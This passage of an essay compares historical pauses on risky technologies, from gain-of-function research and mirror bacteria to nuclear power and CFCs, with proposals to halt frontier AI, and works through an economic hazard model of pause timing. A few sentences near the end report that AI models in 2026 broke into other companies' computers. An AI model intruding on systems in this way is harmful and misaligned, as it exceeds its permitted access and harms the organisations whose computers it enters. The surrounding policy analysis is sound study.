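It is unclear whether anyone broke the pause, because people disagreed about what it covered. NIH decided in 2016 that it did not cover bat coronavirus experiments that a nonprofit, EcoHealth Alliance, was funding in Wuhan. But NIH required the group to stop and tell the agency if an altered virus grew to more than ten times the level of the original. NIH later said that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. This requirement was a small capability-threshold halt, and it depended on the researchers to report their own results.

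In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until they had a stricter policy. He wanted it within 120 days, but it took more than 14 months. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, the July 2026 policy replaces P3CO, the 2017 procedure, and its 2024 successor. It bans federal funding for research that seeks certain outcomes, such as a microbe that spreads more easily, or has a substantial risk of producing them, if the consequences for society could be serious. Less clear cases can still get funding after review by a body independent of the agencies. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

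In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson welcomes the ban and notes that most of its seven categories of research had already appeared in a 2004 expert report. If so, the government had a usable list of dangerous experiments ten years before it first paused any of them, and spent most of the two decades after the report deciding what to do about it. The new policy still contains no safety method and, unlike the 2014 pause, no commitment to resume the banned work.

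### Heritable genome editing

CRISPR-Cas9, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, made it realistic to edit human embryos. In December 2015 an international summit of scientists said that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate. Scientists could still edit embryos in the laboratory, usually for no more than 14 days after fertilisation.

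The halt held for less than three years. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese researcher, announced the birth of two girls from embryos he said he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Hunt (2026), in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*, reports that scientists condemned him and that he received a three-year jail sentence in 2019. A few months after the announcement, 18 scientists and ethicists, including Berg, called for a fixed-term moratorium of perhaps five years, after which each country could decide for itself under certain conditions. Governments never collectively agreed to this, but Hunt says 70 countries now forbid heritable editing by law.

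A single research team therefore broke a halt that nearly everyone else kept, but the breach seems to have strengthened the halt by showing people what they objected to. It did not show that the method is safe, because two children are too few to reveal a risk that affects one child in a hundred, and some harms might not appear until the children are old or have children themselves.

Safety work has continued, much of it outside the restricted field. Hunt writes that CRISPR-Cas9 cuts both strands of the DNA, which in embryos can cause large unintended changes, possibly including the loss of a whole chromosome. A newer technique called base editing changes a single letter. Doctors first used it in 2022, on immune cells for a British teenager with leukaemia, and in 2025 they treated a baby with a rare metabolic disease. Two studies in 2026 used base editing on human embryos with unprecedented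 precision. Amander Clark, a biologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who was not involved in the research, told Hunt that six years earlier she had thought embryo editing "was a non-starter". Companies and governments had a reason to fund better tools because patients needed treatment, even though nobody could use those tools to start a pregnancy.

Scientists say big obstacles remain. One is that the edit may work in some of an embryo's cells and go wrong in others. If one cell in ten has a harmful error and a clinic tests five cells before transferring the embryo, it will miss the error nearly 60 percent of the time. The clinic can't test every cell because that would destroy the embryo.

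Some start-ups are also growing impatient. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names three, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, that were considering edited pregnancies in 2025. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started another company, Origin Genomics. Stein (2026) reports in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that Origin aims to prove that the benefits of correcting disease genes outweigh the risks. If it succeeded, it would meet only the first of the 2015 conditions. Many people object to parents choosing their children's traits however safe the technique is, and experiments can't resolve that objection.

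### Mirror-image bacteria

Many molecules in living things are left- or right-handed, like gloves. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, and a mirror-image bacterium would use right-handed ones. The immune system recognises molecules partly by their shape, so it might fail to detect such a bacterium. The viruses that normally attack bacteria might also be unable to infect it. However, the bacterium could digest fewer of the nutrients around it.

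In December 2024 a group of scientists warned in the journal Science that a robust mirror bacterium might survive and spread if it escaped from a laboratory. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* says that they published a 299-page technical report alongside the warning, and estimated that the ability to make such an organism was at least a decade away. Several of them had hoped to create one but gave up that goal because of their own analysis, which makes their warning more credible than if it had come only from people with no stake in the research. The title of Ireland (2026), *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass, who said that pretty much everyone agrees with that view.

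The condition for lifting the halt is much stricter than the one in 1974. The scientists wanted nobody to create mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence showed that the bacteria would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The 1974 letter on recombinant DNA would have accepted adequate containment as an alternative to better knowledge of the hazards. The stricter condition is reasonable if the scientists are right about the danger. A one-in-ten chance that a single bacterium survives is tolerable when the bacterium is probably harmless, but not when it might spread around the world and nobody could retrieve it.

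The evidence will be hard to get. Researchers can test how immune cells respond to individual mirror molecules, but they can't test whether a whole mirror bacterium can infect an animal without first making one. The Russian-language kz24.news article *Опасность зеркальной жизни* reports that British scientific advisers think the reversed structure could help a bacterium evade the immune system but could also make ordinary cells harder to infect. The halt could therefore last indefinitely even if mirror bacteria were harmless.

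So far the halt has done little harm, because scientists can still make mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Nobody has broken the halt, but nobody yet knows how to make a mirror organism. Wain-Hobson reports that a footnote in the American policy of July 2026 extends its funding ban to the creation of mirror organisms. The halt remains voluntary for privately funded work and in most other countries, and The Straits Times calls for global rules and for checks on orders of synthetic DNA and RNA.

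### What ended each halt

Only the recombinant DNA pause ended mainly because researchers had found a safety method. The gain-of-function pause ended because officials had agreed on a procedure, and less than nine years later the government replaced that procedure with a ban on funding. The halts on heritable editing and mirror bacteria haven't ended. Better tools might eventually help to end the halt on heritable editing, or some country might allow a clinic to go ahead without waiting for them. The halt on mirror bacteria never included a promise to resume the research.

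Donald Fredrickson, the director of NIH at the time, recalled a warning that scientists were "close to mutiny" as they waited for the recombinant DNA guidelines. If NIH had needed another two years to issue the guidelines, some scientists might well have gone back to work without them. Andrew Lewis, a virus researcher at the Asilomar conference, had wanted more data on the risks before any of the work went ahead, but most of that data arrived only after the pause ended.

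Scholars disagree about what the conference achieved. Peterson writes that some see it as a model of how scientists can balance freedom of inquiry with responsibility to the public. Critics such as Susan Wright argue that scientists kept outsiders away from the decision so they could go on governing themselves, which would make the guidelines as much a political settlement as a technical one. The organisers did set aside the questions of biological warfare and of whether anyone should do the research at all, and scientists later lobbied against bills in Congress that would have regulated the research.

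Both accounts can be right. Weakened bacteria are less likely to survive if they escape, whatever their makers' motives were, so the method did reduce the risk from accidents. But it could not address fears of deliberate misuse or objections to the research itself, and these were still unresolved when the pause ended.

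## Technologies restrained for decades, and what the record implies for AI

Biologists held back recombinant DNA research for two years, but people have held back other technologies for decades. Grace argues from such cases that slowing AI would be neither futile nor extreme. The strength of this evidence depends on why each technology stalled. A country that gives up something valuable because it is dangerous provides good evidence that people can make such choices, but a company that drops a project because customers no longer want the product provides hardly any. How much each reason mattered varies widely across nuclear power, solar geoengineering, biological weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals.

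### Nuclear power in the United States

American electricity companies ordered 251 nuclear reactors between 1953 and 1978. By the end of 1982 they had cancelled 100 of them, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983). They had spent about $10 billion on the cancelled reactors, and customers and taxpayers bore most of the loss.

US orders for nuclear reactors fell sharply before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, in March 1979, which people often blame for the decline. Companies ordered 41 reactors in 1973 and only 4 in 1975, and 52 of the 100 cancellations came before 1979. Demand for electricity had been growing much more slowly since 1974. GAO's *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), a study by Congress's audit office, lists this slowdown among five main reasons why companies cancelled or delayed power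 plants of all kinds.

The companies gave lower forecasts of demand as a reason for cancelling about half of the reactors. They cited trouble raising money in 44 cases, changing or uncertain regulation in 37 and cheaper alternatives in 18, while state authorities refused to approve 6 reactors. Many cancellations had more than one reason. The Energy Information Administration concluded that regulation alone was not enough to justify a cancellation, though it could lengthen construction and raise costs until a plant was no longer worth building.

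AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by a research group that Grace co-founded, puts more of the blame on regulation. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s and took 2.4 times as long to build. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. AI Impacts is unsure whether opponents of nuclear power intended this result or the commission had no reason to care if reactors were built.

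The two accounts are largely compatible. The slowdown in demand growth explains why orders stopped suddenly, and higher costs help explain why they didn't come back. Cheap gas later discouraged new reactors too. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, says in *Nuclear Power in the USA* that nobody started building a new reactor between 1977 and 2013, largely because gas looked cheaper and earlier projects had run late. Companies had announced up to 30 new reactors by late 2008 but shelved most of them when gas prices fell, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026).

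The United States never had a national ban on new reactors, though regulators stopped issuing operating licences for 10 months after the Three Mile Island accident. In 1976 California passed a law, with no end date, that stopped the state from approving sites for new plants until, among other things, someone had resolved the problem of nuclear waste. Fifty years later the country still has no permanent store for its spent fuel, which shows that a condition for lifting a restriction can sound like a short technical task and still go unmet for decades.

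AI Impacts estimates the effects of restraining nuclear power by supposing that it supplied another fifth of American electricity, or about 800 million megawatt-hours a year. If it replaced coal and were $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper, it would save $16 billion a year. Coal kills about 25 people per million megawatt-hours, mostly through air pollution, and nuclear power about 0.03, so the switch would also prevent some 20,000 early deaths a year. If nuclear power replaced gas instead, it would prevent about 2,000 deaths a year and save almost no money.

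The death figures are fairly reliable, but the $16 billion figure depends on whether American companies can build reactors far more cheaply than they do now. South Korean companies build them for about a quarter of the American cost. The coal figures also fit past decades better than the present, because coal's share of American electricity fell from 45 percent in 2010 to 20 percent in 2022.

The restraint is now weakening. The 94 remaining reactors produce about a fifth of the country's electricity, and demand is growing again, partly because of data centres. Owners plan to restart three closed reactors, including one at Three Mile Island that would power a data centre. In 2025 President Trump set a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050. Rising demand would not have changed so much so quickly if fear of accidents had been the main obstacle.

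### Outdoor experiments in solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, most likely with fine particles in the stratosphere. Volcanoes do this naturally. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, the world cooled by about half a degree Celsius for a year or so. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, estimates that the technique could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth of that. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation*, a companion case study on geoengineering, lists possible harms, including damage to the ozone layer and shifts in rainfall.

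Researchers at Harvard University planned a small test called SCoPEx, the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment. A balloon about 20 kilometres up would have released up to 2 kilograms of particles, such as chalk dust, and then flown back through the plume to measure them. A flight planned for June 2021 over northern Sweden would have tested only the balloon and its equipment, without releasing particles. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, and several environmental groups objected to the whole project. The Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight in March 2021, and Harvard ended the project in March 2024.

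Of the four cases, this one shows the effect of opposition most clearly. The experiment was cheap, the scientists wanted to do it and no law forbade it. Jeffrey Heninger, who researched the AI Impacts cases, writes in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that geoengineering isn't explicitly illegal, but opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even research. Korzekwa notes that opponents object to experiments because nobody has shown the method to be safe, but that part of the reason nobody has is that opponents block even small experiments.

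It is much less clear that anyone resisted a strong temptation to use the technique. A cooler climate would benefit billions of people, but no company could charge them for it. Korzekwa isn't surprised that nobody has deployed it, because it would work within months or years and the damage from warming is not yet very high. So far, the restraint has mainly deprived the world of knowledge. That gap could become serious if a government facing a deadly heatwave decided to use the technique anyway.

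The norm against geoengineering also depends on who respects it. For years climate scientists avoided even writing about the subject. Then in 2006 the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen published a paper on it, and within about two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. In 2022 an American start-up released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking the government, which then said it would ban such experiments. In 2025 ARIA, the British agency behind Safeguarded AI, agreed to fund several small outdoor experiments, subject to environmental checks and local consultation.

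### Biological weapons

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. Members may still work on vaccines and other defences. More than 180 countries have joined.

Moral disgust and fear of epidemics played a part in this, but the weapons were also not very useful to the countries that gave them up. Germs act slowly, the wind can blow them back over the army that released them, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies. American officials saw that a cheap weapon of mass destruction would mostly help weaker countries. Grace lists nuclear, biological and perhaps chemical weapons among her examples of restraint, but adds that maybe they just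 aren't useful.

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people and officially made medicines and vaccines. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992. Korzekwa warns that governments will do things widely seen as unethical if they can do them in secret, and he calls the Soviet programme the best example he can think of.

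The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and negotiations to add an inspection system collapsed in 2001. Inspections would have been difficult anyway, because a fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon.

Keeping to the ban cost its members little money. The greater burden was risk, because for nearly two decades they relied on a promise that a rival was breaking. The ban probably reduced the number of countries with biological weapons, but the largest biological weapons programme in history grew while the ban was in force. A treaty that nearly everyone joins can therefore still fail to stop the participant that matters most.

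### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once cooled refrigerators and propelled the spray from aerosol cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

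The Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in 1987, at first required richer countries to halve their use of CFCs by about the end of the century. Later amendments turned the cut into a ban, which took effect in 1996 for richer countries and 2010 for poorer ones. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and countries have eliminated around 99 percent of the banned chemicals.

Safety policy was clearly the main cause of the restraint on CFCs, which worked well, made money and had a growing market. Public alarm mattered mostly because it pushed governments to act.

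The ban was cheap because chemists could replace CFCs with related compounds that did the same jobs. The threat of regulation helped bring these to market. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, dropped its search for substitutes around 1980, when new rules looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when they looked likely again. Richer countries have since put more than $4 billion into a fund that helps poorer ones make the change, an average of well under $200 million a year. But one family of substitutes, the hydrofluorocarbons, consists largely of powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut those as well.

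Cheating on the CFC ban was easier to detect than cheating on the biological weapons ban. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising. Air samples from South Korea and Japan helped them trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

### The argument from history

People who cite these cases in debates about AI usually have an argument like this in mind:

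1. People have delayed valuable technologies for long periods.
2. AI resembles those technologies in the ways that matter.
3. So people can delay AI.

Grace supports the first premise with a long list that also includes fracking, genetically modified food and much medical research. She says American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year. She also gives an example that involved no restraint. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould kills bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, when bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think.

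The penicillin example supports her argument less than the vaccine example does. It shows that people can overlook something valuable, but nobody is overlooking AI. Once researchers understood what penicillin could do, they developed it very quickly.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* applies a stricter test, looking for cases in which someone could expect to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. A company that cancels a reactor because nobody needs the electricity fails this test, but a government that gives up cheap, clean power because voters fear accidents comes closer to passing. Italy's voters, for example, turned against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum after the Chernobyl disaster, and in 2011, 94 percent rejected a plan to bring it back.

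*Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, adds many military examples. Countries started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which would have scattered radioactive dust. Maas thinks the record of restraint is imperfect but better than one would expect from self-interested countries, and often better than people expected at the time.

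The first premise is therefore true, although deliberate concern about safety explains only some of the delays. Most of the disagreement is about the second premise.

### How closely AI resembles them

| Technology | Who gains by going ahead | Military value | Can others see it? | Who has to hold back | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in the US | Electricity companies, if demand grows | Low for a country that already has nuclear weapons | Yes | Dozens of companies under one regulator | Coal, then gas |
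| Solar geoengineering | Billions of people, a little each | Low | Yes, if it is large | A small research field, and outsiders | Cutting emissions, but slowly |
| Biological weapons | Armed forces | Doubtful for major powers | Barely | Every government | Other weapons |
| CFCs | Chemical companies | Low | Yes, from air samples | A modest number of manufacturers | Similar chemicals |
| Frontier AI | Developers and their customers | High | Data centres yes, their work much less | A few leading developers, with others behind them | Weaker AI, or people |

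**Commercial value.** Korzekwa says his cases may not show strong resistance to temptation, mainly because it is unclear who could have collected the gains. He expects AI developers to capture the value they create more easily than anyone could with nuclear power or geoengineering. AI also pays off sooner. Two reactors completed in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 took about a decade to build, while a commenter on *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* says a developer can train and release an AI system within a year and probably break even a few years later. AI developers can also sell the results of nearly every step of development, and Maas adds that restraint has been easier when a technology took many steps to build and earned nothing along the way.

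Grace replies that an AI that would probably kill its makers has no value to them, so they need no more willpower to avoid it than people need to avoid eating sand. This is right about anyone who shares her assessment of the danger, but few developers would think they were building the deadly model. Her argument does not help with a developer who thinks the danger is small, or who thinks the next model is profitable and safe and only some later one is deadly.

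**Military value.** The major powers gave up biological weapons partly because they had other weapons that worked better. AI could help with intelligence, cyberattacks, logistics and weapons design, and no other technology helps with all of these. Abandoned nuclear weapons programmes are a better precedent, because nuclear weapons are valuable to a country that fears invasion. But many of the countries that abandoned their programmes had a powerful ally's promise of protection, and the countries with the largest arsenals have kept them. This history therefore gives more reason to hope that latecomers can be stopped than that the leaders can.

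**Visibility.** Nobody can hide the construction of a nuclear power station for long. A large data centre is also hard to hide, but Korzekwa points out that it may be hard to tell whether the machines inside are training an AI or updating a search engine. This makes AI development harder to monitor than a reactor but easier than a vaccine factory. Whether rivals could trust a slowdown would depend largely on whether inspectors could tell these uses apart.

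**Number of actors.** Only a few companies can build the most capable models, and all of them need advanced chips. This currently makes restraint easier, but it may not last. Heninger argues that preventing a technology from being invented is much easier than stopping it from spreading, because countries that could never have invented it can often copy it. If he is right, restraint would work best before anyone has built the dangerous system, which is also when the evidence of danger is weakest.

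**Substitutes.** CFCs had a replacement that did almost the same job. Older and more specialised AI systems could do some of what a more capable general system would do, and people could do much of the rest, as they do now. But customers want the more capable system because it does things the substitutes can't, or does them more cheaply.

A provably safe design would be the ideal substitute. If developers could offer most of the benefits of advanced AI with a guarantee of safety, people would lose little from a ban on the unsafe kind, just as they lost little when CFCs were banned. The DuPont example suggests that a credible threat of a ban would also make companies work harder on the safe version. But DuPont's chemists already knew of compounds that might work, and their problem was mainly how to make them at a reasonable price. Nobody has a provably safe general-purpose AI system. If the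 search for one is unlikely to succeed, a halt has to hold without the kind of substitute that made the Montreal Protocol easy.

AI is therefore a poor match for the restrained technologies on commercial value, military value and substitutes, a partial match on visibility, and, for now, a fairly good match on the number of actors. Maas similarly finds that the features behind past restraint, including public aversion, are mostly absent or weaker in AI. Public aversion can change quickly, however. Korzekwa thought in 2023 that the public was ready to support concrete limits on AI, and the intrusions by AI systems in 2026 gave people better reasons to want such limits.

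The restraint on AI might also have to be more complete than any of these. Korzekwa notes that two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so each plant left unbuilt reduces the risk. The United States has 94 of the world's 439 reactors. If it closed all of them, the worldwide risk of an accident would fall by something like a fifth, even if France kept its 57 running. But if one uncontrolled AI system could endanger everyone, stopping four developers out of five might reduce the danger by much less than four-fifths. Historians can reasonably call American nuclear power a case of long restraint even though another 80 reactors are under construction around the world, but nobody worried about losing control of AI would call it a success if one country held back while others kept building.

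AI development could still be restrained. Nuclear power stalled in the United States without a ban because strict rules made it slow and expensive to build, and licensing could do the same to AI. But supporters of delay should not expect AI to stall for decades just because nuclear power did.

### Which cases get counted

Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which need further study. The list shows that restraint happens, but not how often, because nobody knows how many technologies people could have restrained. Restraint would be normal if there were 200 such technologies, but would happen only about 3 percent of the time if there were 5,000.

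Maas thinks people usually undercount the technologies that have been restrained. People remember the weapons that armies used and the treaties that failed, but a technology that nobody built is barely recorded, if at all. People may also fail to recognize a deliberate decision. When a government has rejected a weapon because of its dangers, later readers tend to assume that the weapon would never have worked, and that the government would have raced to build it if it could have.

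It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and credit restraint when a technology had little use or worked poorly. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and it was never built. That is impressive restraint if the bomb would have been useful, but it is hard to think of a target that needed it. Maas also cites electric cars, which sold as well as petrol cars in the United States in the 1900s and then declined, he says, because buyers found petrol cars more masculine and better for touring. Heavy batteries and short range would explain much of that decline even if fashion played no part.

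One way to separate these cases is by whether the technology was widely used anywhere. France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power, so countries that refused it gave up something that works. CFCs were already in millions of refrigerators when governments banned them. These are good examples of restraint because people had seen the technology's value. No country has tried solar geoengineering on a large scale, so the claim that it might be worth trillions of dollars rests on calculation, and nobody knows how strong the temptation to use it has been.

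Restraint can also end. In 2022 American nuclear power looked like a technology that people had more or less given up, but a list made in 2040 might describe it as one that paused for a few decades until data centres needed the electricity. Any list drawn up today will make restraint look more durable than it is, because it counts as successes some cases that will later end.

### Delay without added safety

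Even a perfect record of restraint would show only that people can hold a technology back, not that the technology becomes safer in the meantime. Obeying the Montreal Protocol was enough to make the world safer because the danger came from releasing the chemicals, so every tonne kept out of the air helped.

Nuclear power went differently. Until about 1970, Korzekwa says, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut construction costs by a steady fraction, as happens with most technologies. After that, companies built fewer plants and tried fewer small design variations, so they learned more slowly how to build reactors cheaply and safely. Meanwhile people burned coal, and AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing half of Germany's reactors caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution and cost $3.4 billion a year in operating expenses and climate damage, against a benefit of $0.2 billion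 from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents.

People who impose a delay may also delay the wrong things. Korzekwa thinks the Chernobyl accident was a strong argument for designing reactors responsibly, but much of the public took it as an argument for having none. Regulators have little reason to correct this kind of mistake, because people blame them for approving something that goes wrong but rarely for rejecting something that would have gone well. Public anger about AI could likewise produce rules that delay medical software for years but barely restrict the training of the most capable models.

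Geoengineering is the closest warning for AI. Opponents have for decades kept people from releasing particles into the stratosphere, and scientists still know little about what a large release would do, so the first one would be about as dangerous now as it was before. Similarly, after a ten-year halt to frontier AI, building a stronger system would be just as dangerous if nobody had used the time to learn how to control it.

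## When delay lowers the risk and when it raises it

A halt to AI during which researchers learn little could raise the total risk, because the AI systems already in use would still pose some danger during the halt. Whether a delay lowers the risk depends largely on how fast safety researchers learn during it, how dangerous the waiting is, and how much danger still lies ahead. In Gan's model of AI pacing, these quantities determine when a delay is worthwhile.

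### The hazard equation

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, writes the monthly hazard as

hazard = (*h* + *k* × pace) × e^(−*S*)

- *h* is the state hazard, the monthly danger of having the current systems in use. It rises as the systems become more capable.
- *k* is the step hazard for each unit of capability that developers gain. Capability runs from 0, when AI can do all software engineering, to 1, when it outperforms top human experts at virtually every mental task.
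- The pace is the number of units developers gain per month, so *k* × pace is the step hazard per month.
- *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and e is about 2.718. Gan measures *S* by its effect on the hazard. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard, and adding another 0.69 halves it again.

Suppose *h* is 0.02, *k* is 0.6 and developers gain 0.05 units a month. With no safety knowledge, the hazard is 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.05 a month. Gaining 0.1 units takes two months, for a total hazard of 0.10. Halving the pace looks safer by the month, because the monthly hazard falls to 0.035, but the same gain takes four months and the total rises to 0.14. The steps contribute 0.06 either way, while the state hazard's contribution doubles from 0.04 to 0.08.

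If the total hazard is *H*, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). That chance is about 9.5 percent for a total hazard of 0.10 and about 70 percent for a total of 1.2.

This is one author's working paper, and its inputs are judgments rather than measurements. Gan takes the main ones from the AI Futures Project, which supposes that going from 0 to 1 at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and that a strict safety regime would cut that chance to about 40 percent. Gan treats the regime as a 12-month pause and calculates that, to get the same result, each month of safety research must remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. The model therefore can't show that a pause would work, because it assumes this from the start, but it can show what else would have to be true if one did.

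The equation also assumes that knowledge reduces both kinds of hazard by the same fraction, so in the basic version, what researchers learn from today's models protects people just as well from much stronger ones. Gan later relaxes this assumption, and the change matters a good deal for timing.

### What a year's pause gains and costs

This example of a 12-month pause uses illustrative numbers that are not from Gan's paper. Systems already in use have a hazard of 0.01 a month, and future development has a total hazard of 1.2. After the pause, developers follow the same path at the same pace as they would have without it. The table shows how the result depends on what researchers learn during the pause.

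| Added to *S* during the pause | Hazard during the pause | Hazard afterwards | Total | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 70% |
| 0 | 0.12 | 1.20 | 1.32 | 73% |
| 0.05 | 0.12 | 1.14 | 1.26 | 72% |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 1.09 | 1.20 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 63% |
| 1.03 | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 40% |

If research removes 8.3 percent of the later hazard each month, as the AI Futures Project's judgments imply, a year of it adds 1.03 to *S*. That lowers the later hazard by 0.77, while waiting adds a hazard of at most 0.12. If the year adds only 0.05 to *S*, the later hazard falls by about 0.06 while waiting adds about 0.12, so the pause raises the risk. To break even, the year has to add 0.1 to *S*, which requires research to remove about 0.8 percent of the later hazard each month, roughly a tenth of the rate those judgments imply.

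The general rule is that a pause lowers the risk when

monthly growth of *S* × hazard still ahead > state hazard of the current systems

With the numbers above, the growth of *S* has to exceed 0.01 ÷ 1.2 = 0.0083 a month, or 0.1 over the year.

The rule depends on the ratio of two hazards, so people can agree on whether a pause lowers the risk even if they disagree about how dangerous AI is. If every hazard in the example were a tenth as large, the break-even would still be 0.1. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the chance of catastrophe are 5 to 10 percent, far below 75 percent. Those researchers could accept the rule and still oppose a pause, because they would expect it to prevent less harm while delaying the benefits of AI just as long.

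A government can also make a pause easier to justify by restricting the most dangerous uses of existing systems while it lasts. If the restrictions cut the hazard of waiting from 0.01 to 0.002 a month, the break-even value would fall from 0.1 to 0.02.

A 2021 model by Damon Binder has a similar rule. As *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes it, the best time to launch superintelligence is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard, which is the yearly chance of some other disaster. Suppose a launch today has an 80 percent chance of going well, and another year of research would raise that to 82 percent. This is a proportional improvement of 2.5 percent, so waiting is worthwhile if the background hazard is 0.5 percent a year. Once the chance of success reaches 98 percent and another year would add only 0.1 percentage points, it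 is better to launch.

The two rules are mathematically the same. If *A* is the hazard still ahead, the chance of getting through it is e^(−*A*), and a month of research that adds a small amount *m* to *S* raises that chance by a proportion of about *m* × *A*. The models differ in why waiting is dangerous. In Binder's model, the danger is background risk that a successful launch would end, while in Gan's it comes from AI systems already in use. People face both dangers, so a full calculation would add them, and the break-even would be somewhat higher than either model gives alone.

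### If nobody learns anything

Gan finds that a pause doesn't always do harm, even if safety research achieves nothing. The pause exposes people to the current systems for longer, but it can also shorten their exposure to more dangerous ones. In the scenario, a lab's computing power doubles every six months even while it isn't developing stronger models. A lab that pauses for a year at the very start has four times as much computing power when it resumes, so it spends less time at each of the later, more dangerous levels of capability.

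The pause adds 0.028 to the total hazard while the lab waits and removes 0.201 afterwards. The chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points, from 75 percent to about 70, even though nobody learns anything during the pause. A pause that starts at month 12.8 leaves the chance unchanged, because the system the lab is holding by then is more dangerous. A pause that starts at month 15 raises the chance by 7.7 points.

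Pausing for the sake of that 4.7-point reduction would be unwise. The reduction comes from hurrying through the most dangerous part of development, and Gan assumes that hurrying doesn't make a given step any riskier. Many people who worry about a pause believe that hurrying does make each step riskier.

Other kinds of slowdown do worse when research is useless. Limiting capability research to 7.7 percent of a lab's computing power, instead of the usual 50 percent, delays the end of the process by a year and raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Making labs do their research with AI models that are 21 months old raises that chance by 16.8 points, because most of the delay comes near the end, when each extra month is most dangerous.

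A cap on monthly risk can fail for a similar reason. Gan's version limits the hazard for the whole industry to about 0.049 a month, which would add up to about a 95 percent chance of catastrophe if it lasted five years. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as the AI Futures Project's judgments imply, labs have to slow down so much that they fall 52 months behind, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 75 to 95 percent.

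For someone who doubts that safety research works, an early pause is a safer choice than a gradual slowdown because it means waiting while AI systems are least dangerous. This holds only if developers don't become reckless when they resume.

### Learning from the systems that matter

The examples so far assume that safety research is equally productive during a pause, but a pause could make it less productive. Engineers usually make complicated things safe by building them, watching how they fail and fixing the faults. Critics of a pause argue that it would disrupt this process by confining researchers to existing models. Researchers would have to guess at any new ways the next generation might fail. Before large language models, safety researchers had little to experiment on and worked mostly on theory, which by MIRI's own account progressed far too slowly.

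This objection was stronger in 2023, when the most capable model was GPT-4 and one could argue that researchers had little left to learn from it. The models of 2026 have broken into other companies' computers, and their developers are still working out why. That gives researchers enough to study during a pause of a year or two. The objection is also stronger against a long halt, because after ten years of studying the same models, researchers would probably be learning very little.

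A pause can also speed up or slow down safety research, depending on how the lab uses its computers. In Gan's scenario, a lab normally gives 5 percent of its computing power to safety research and 50 percent to capability research. If the lab moves the capability share to safety during a pause, safety research gets eleven times as much computing power, and researchers learn 2.16 times as fast. The gain in learning is much smaller because Gan assumes diminishing returns, and that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power. If the lab instead uses all its computers to serve customers, learning falls to half its usual speed. Researchers would therefore learn more than four times as much in the first kind of pause as in the second, if both lasted equally long.

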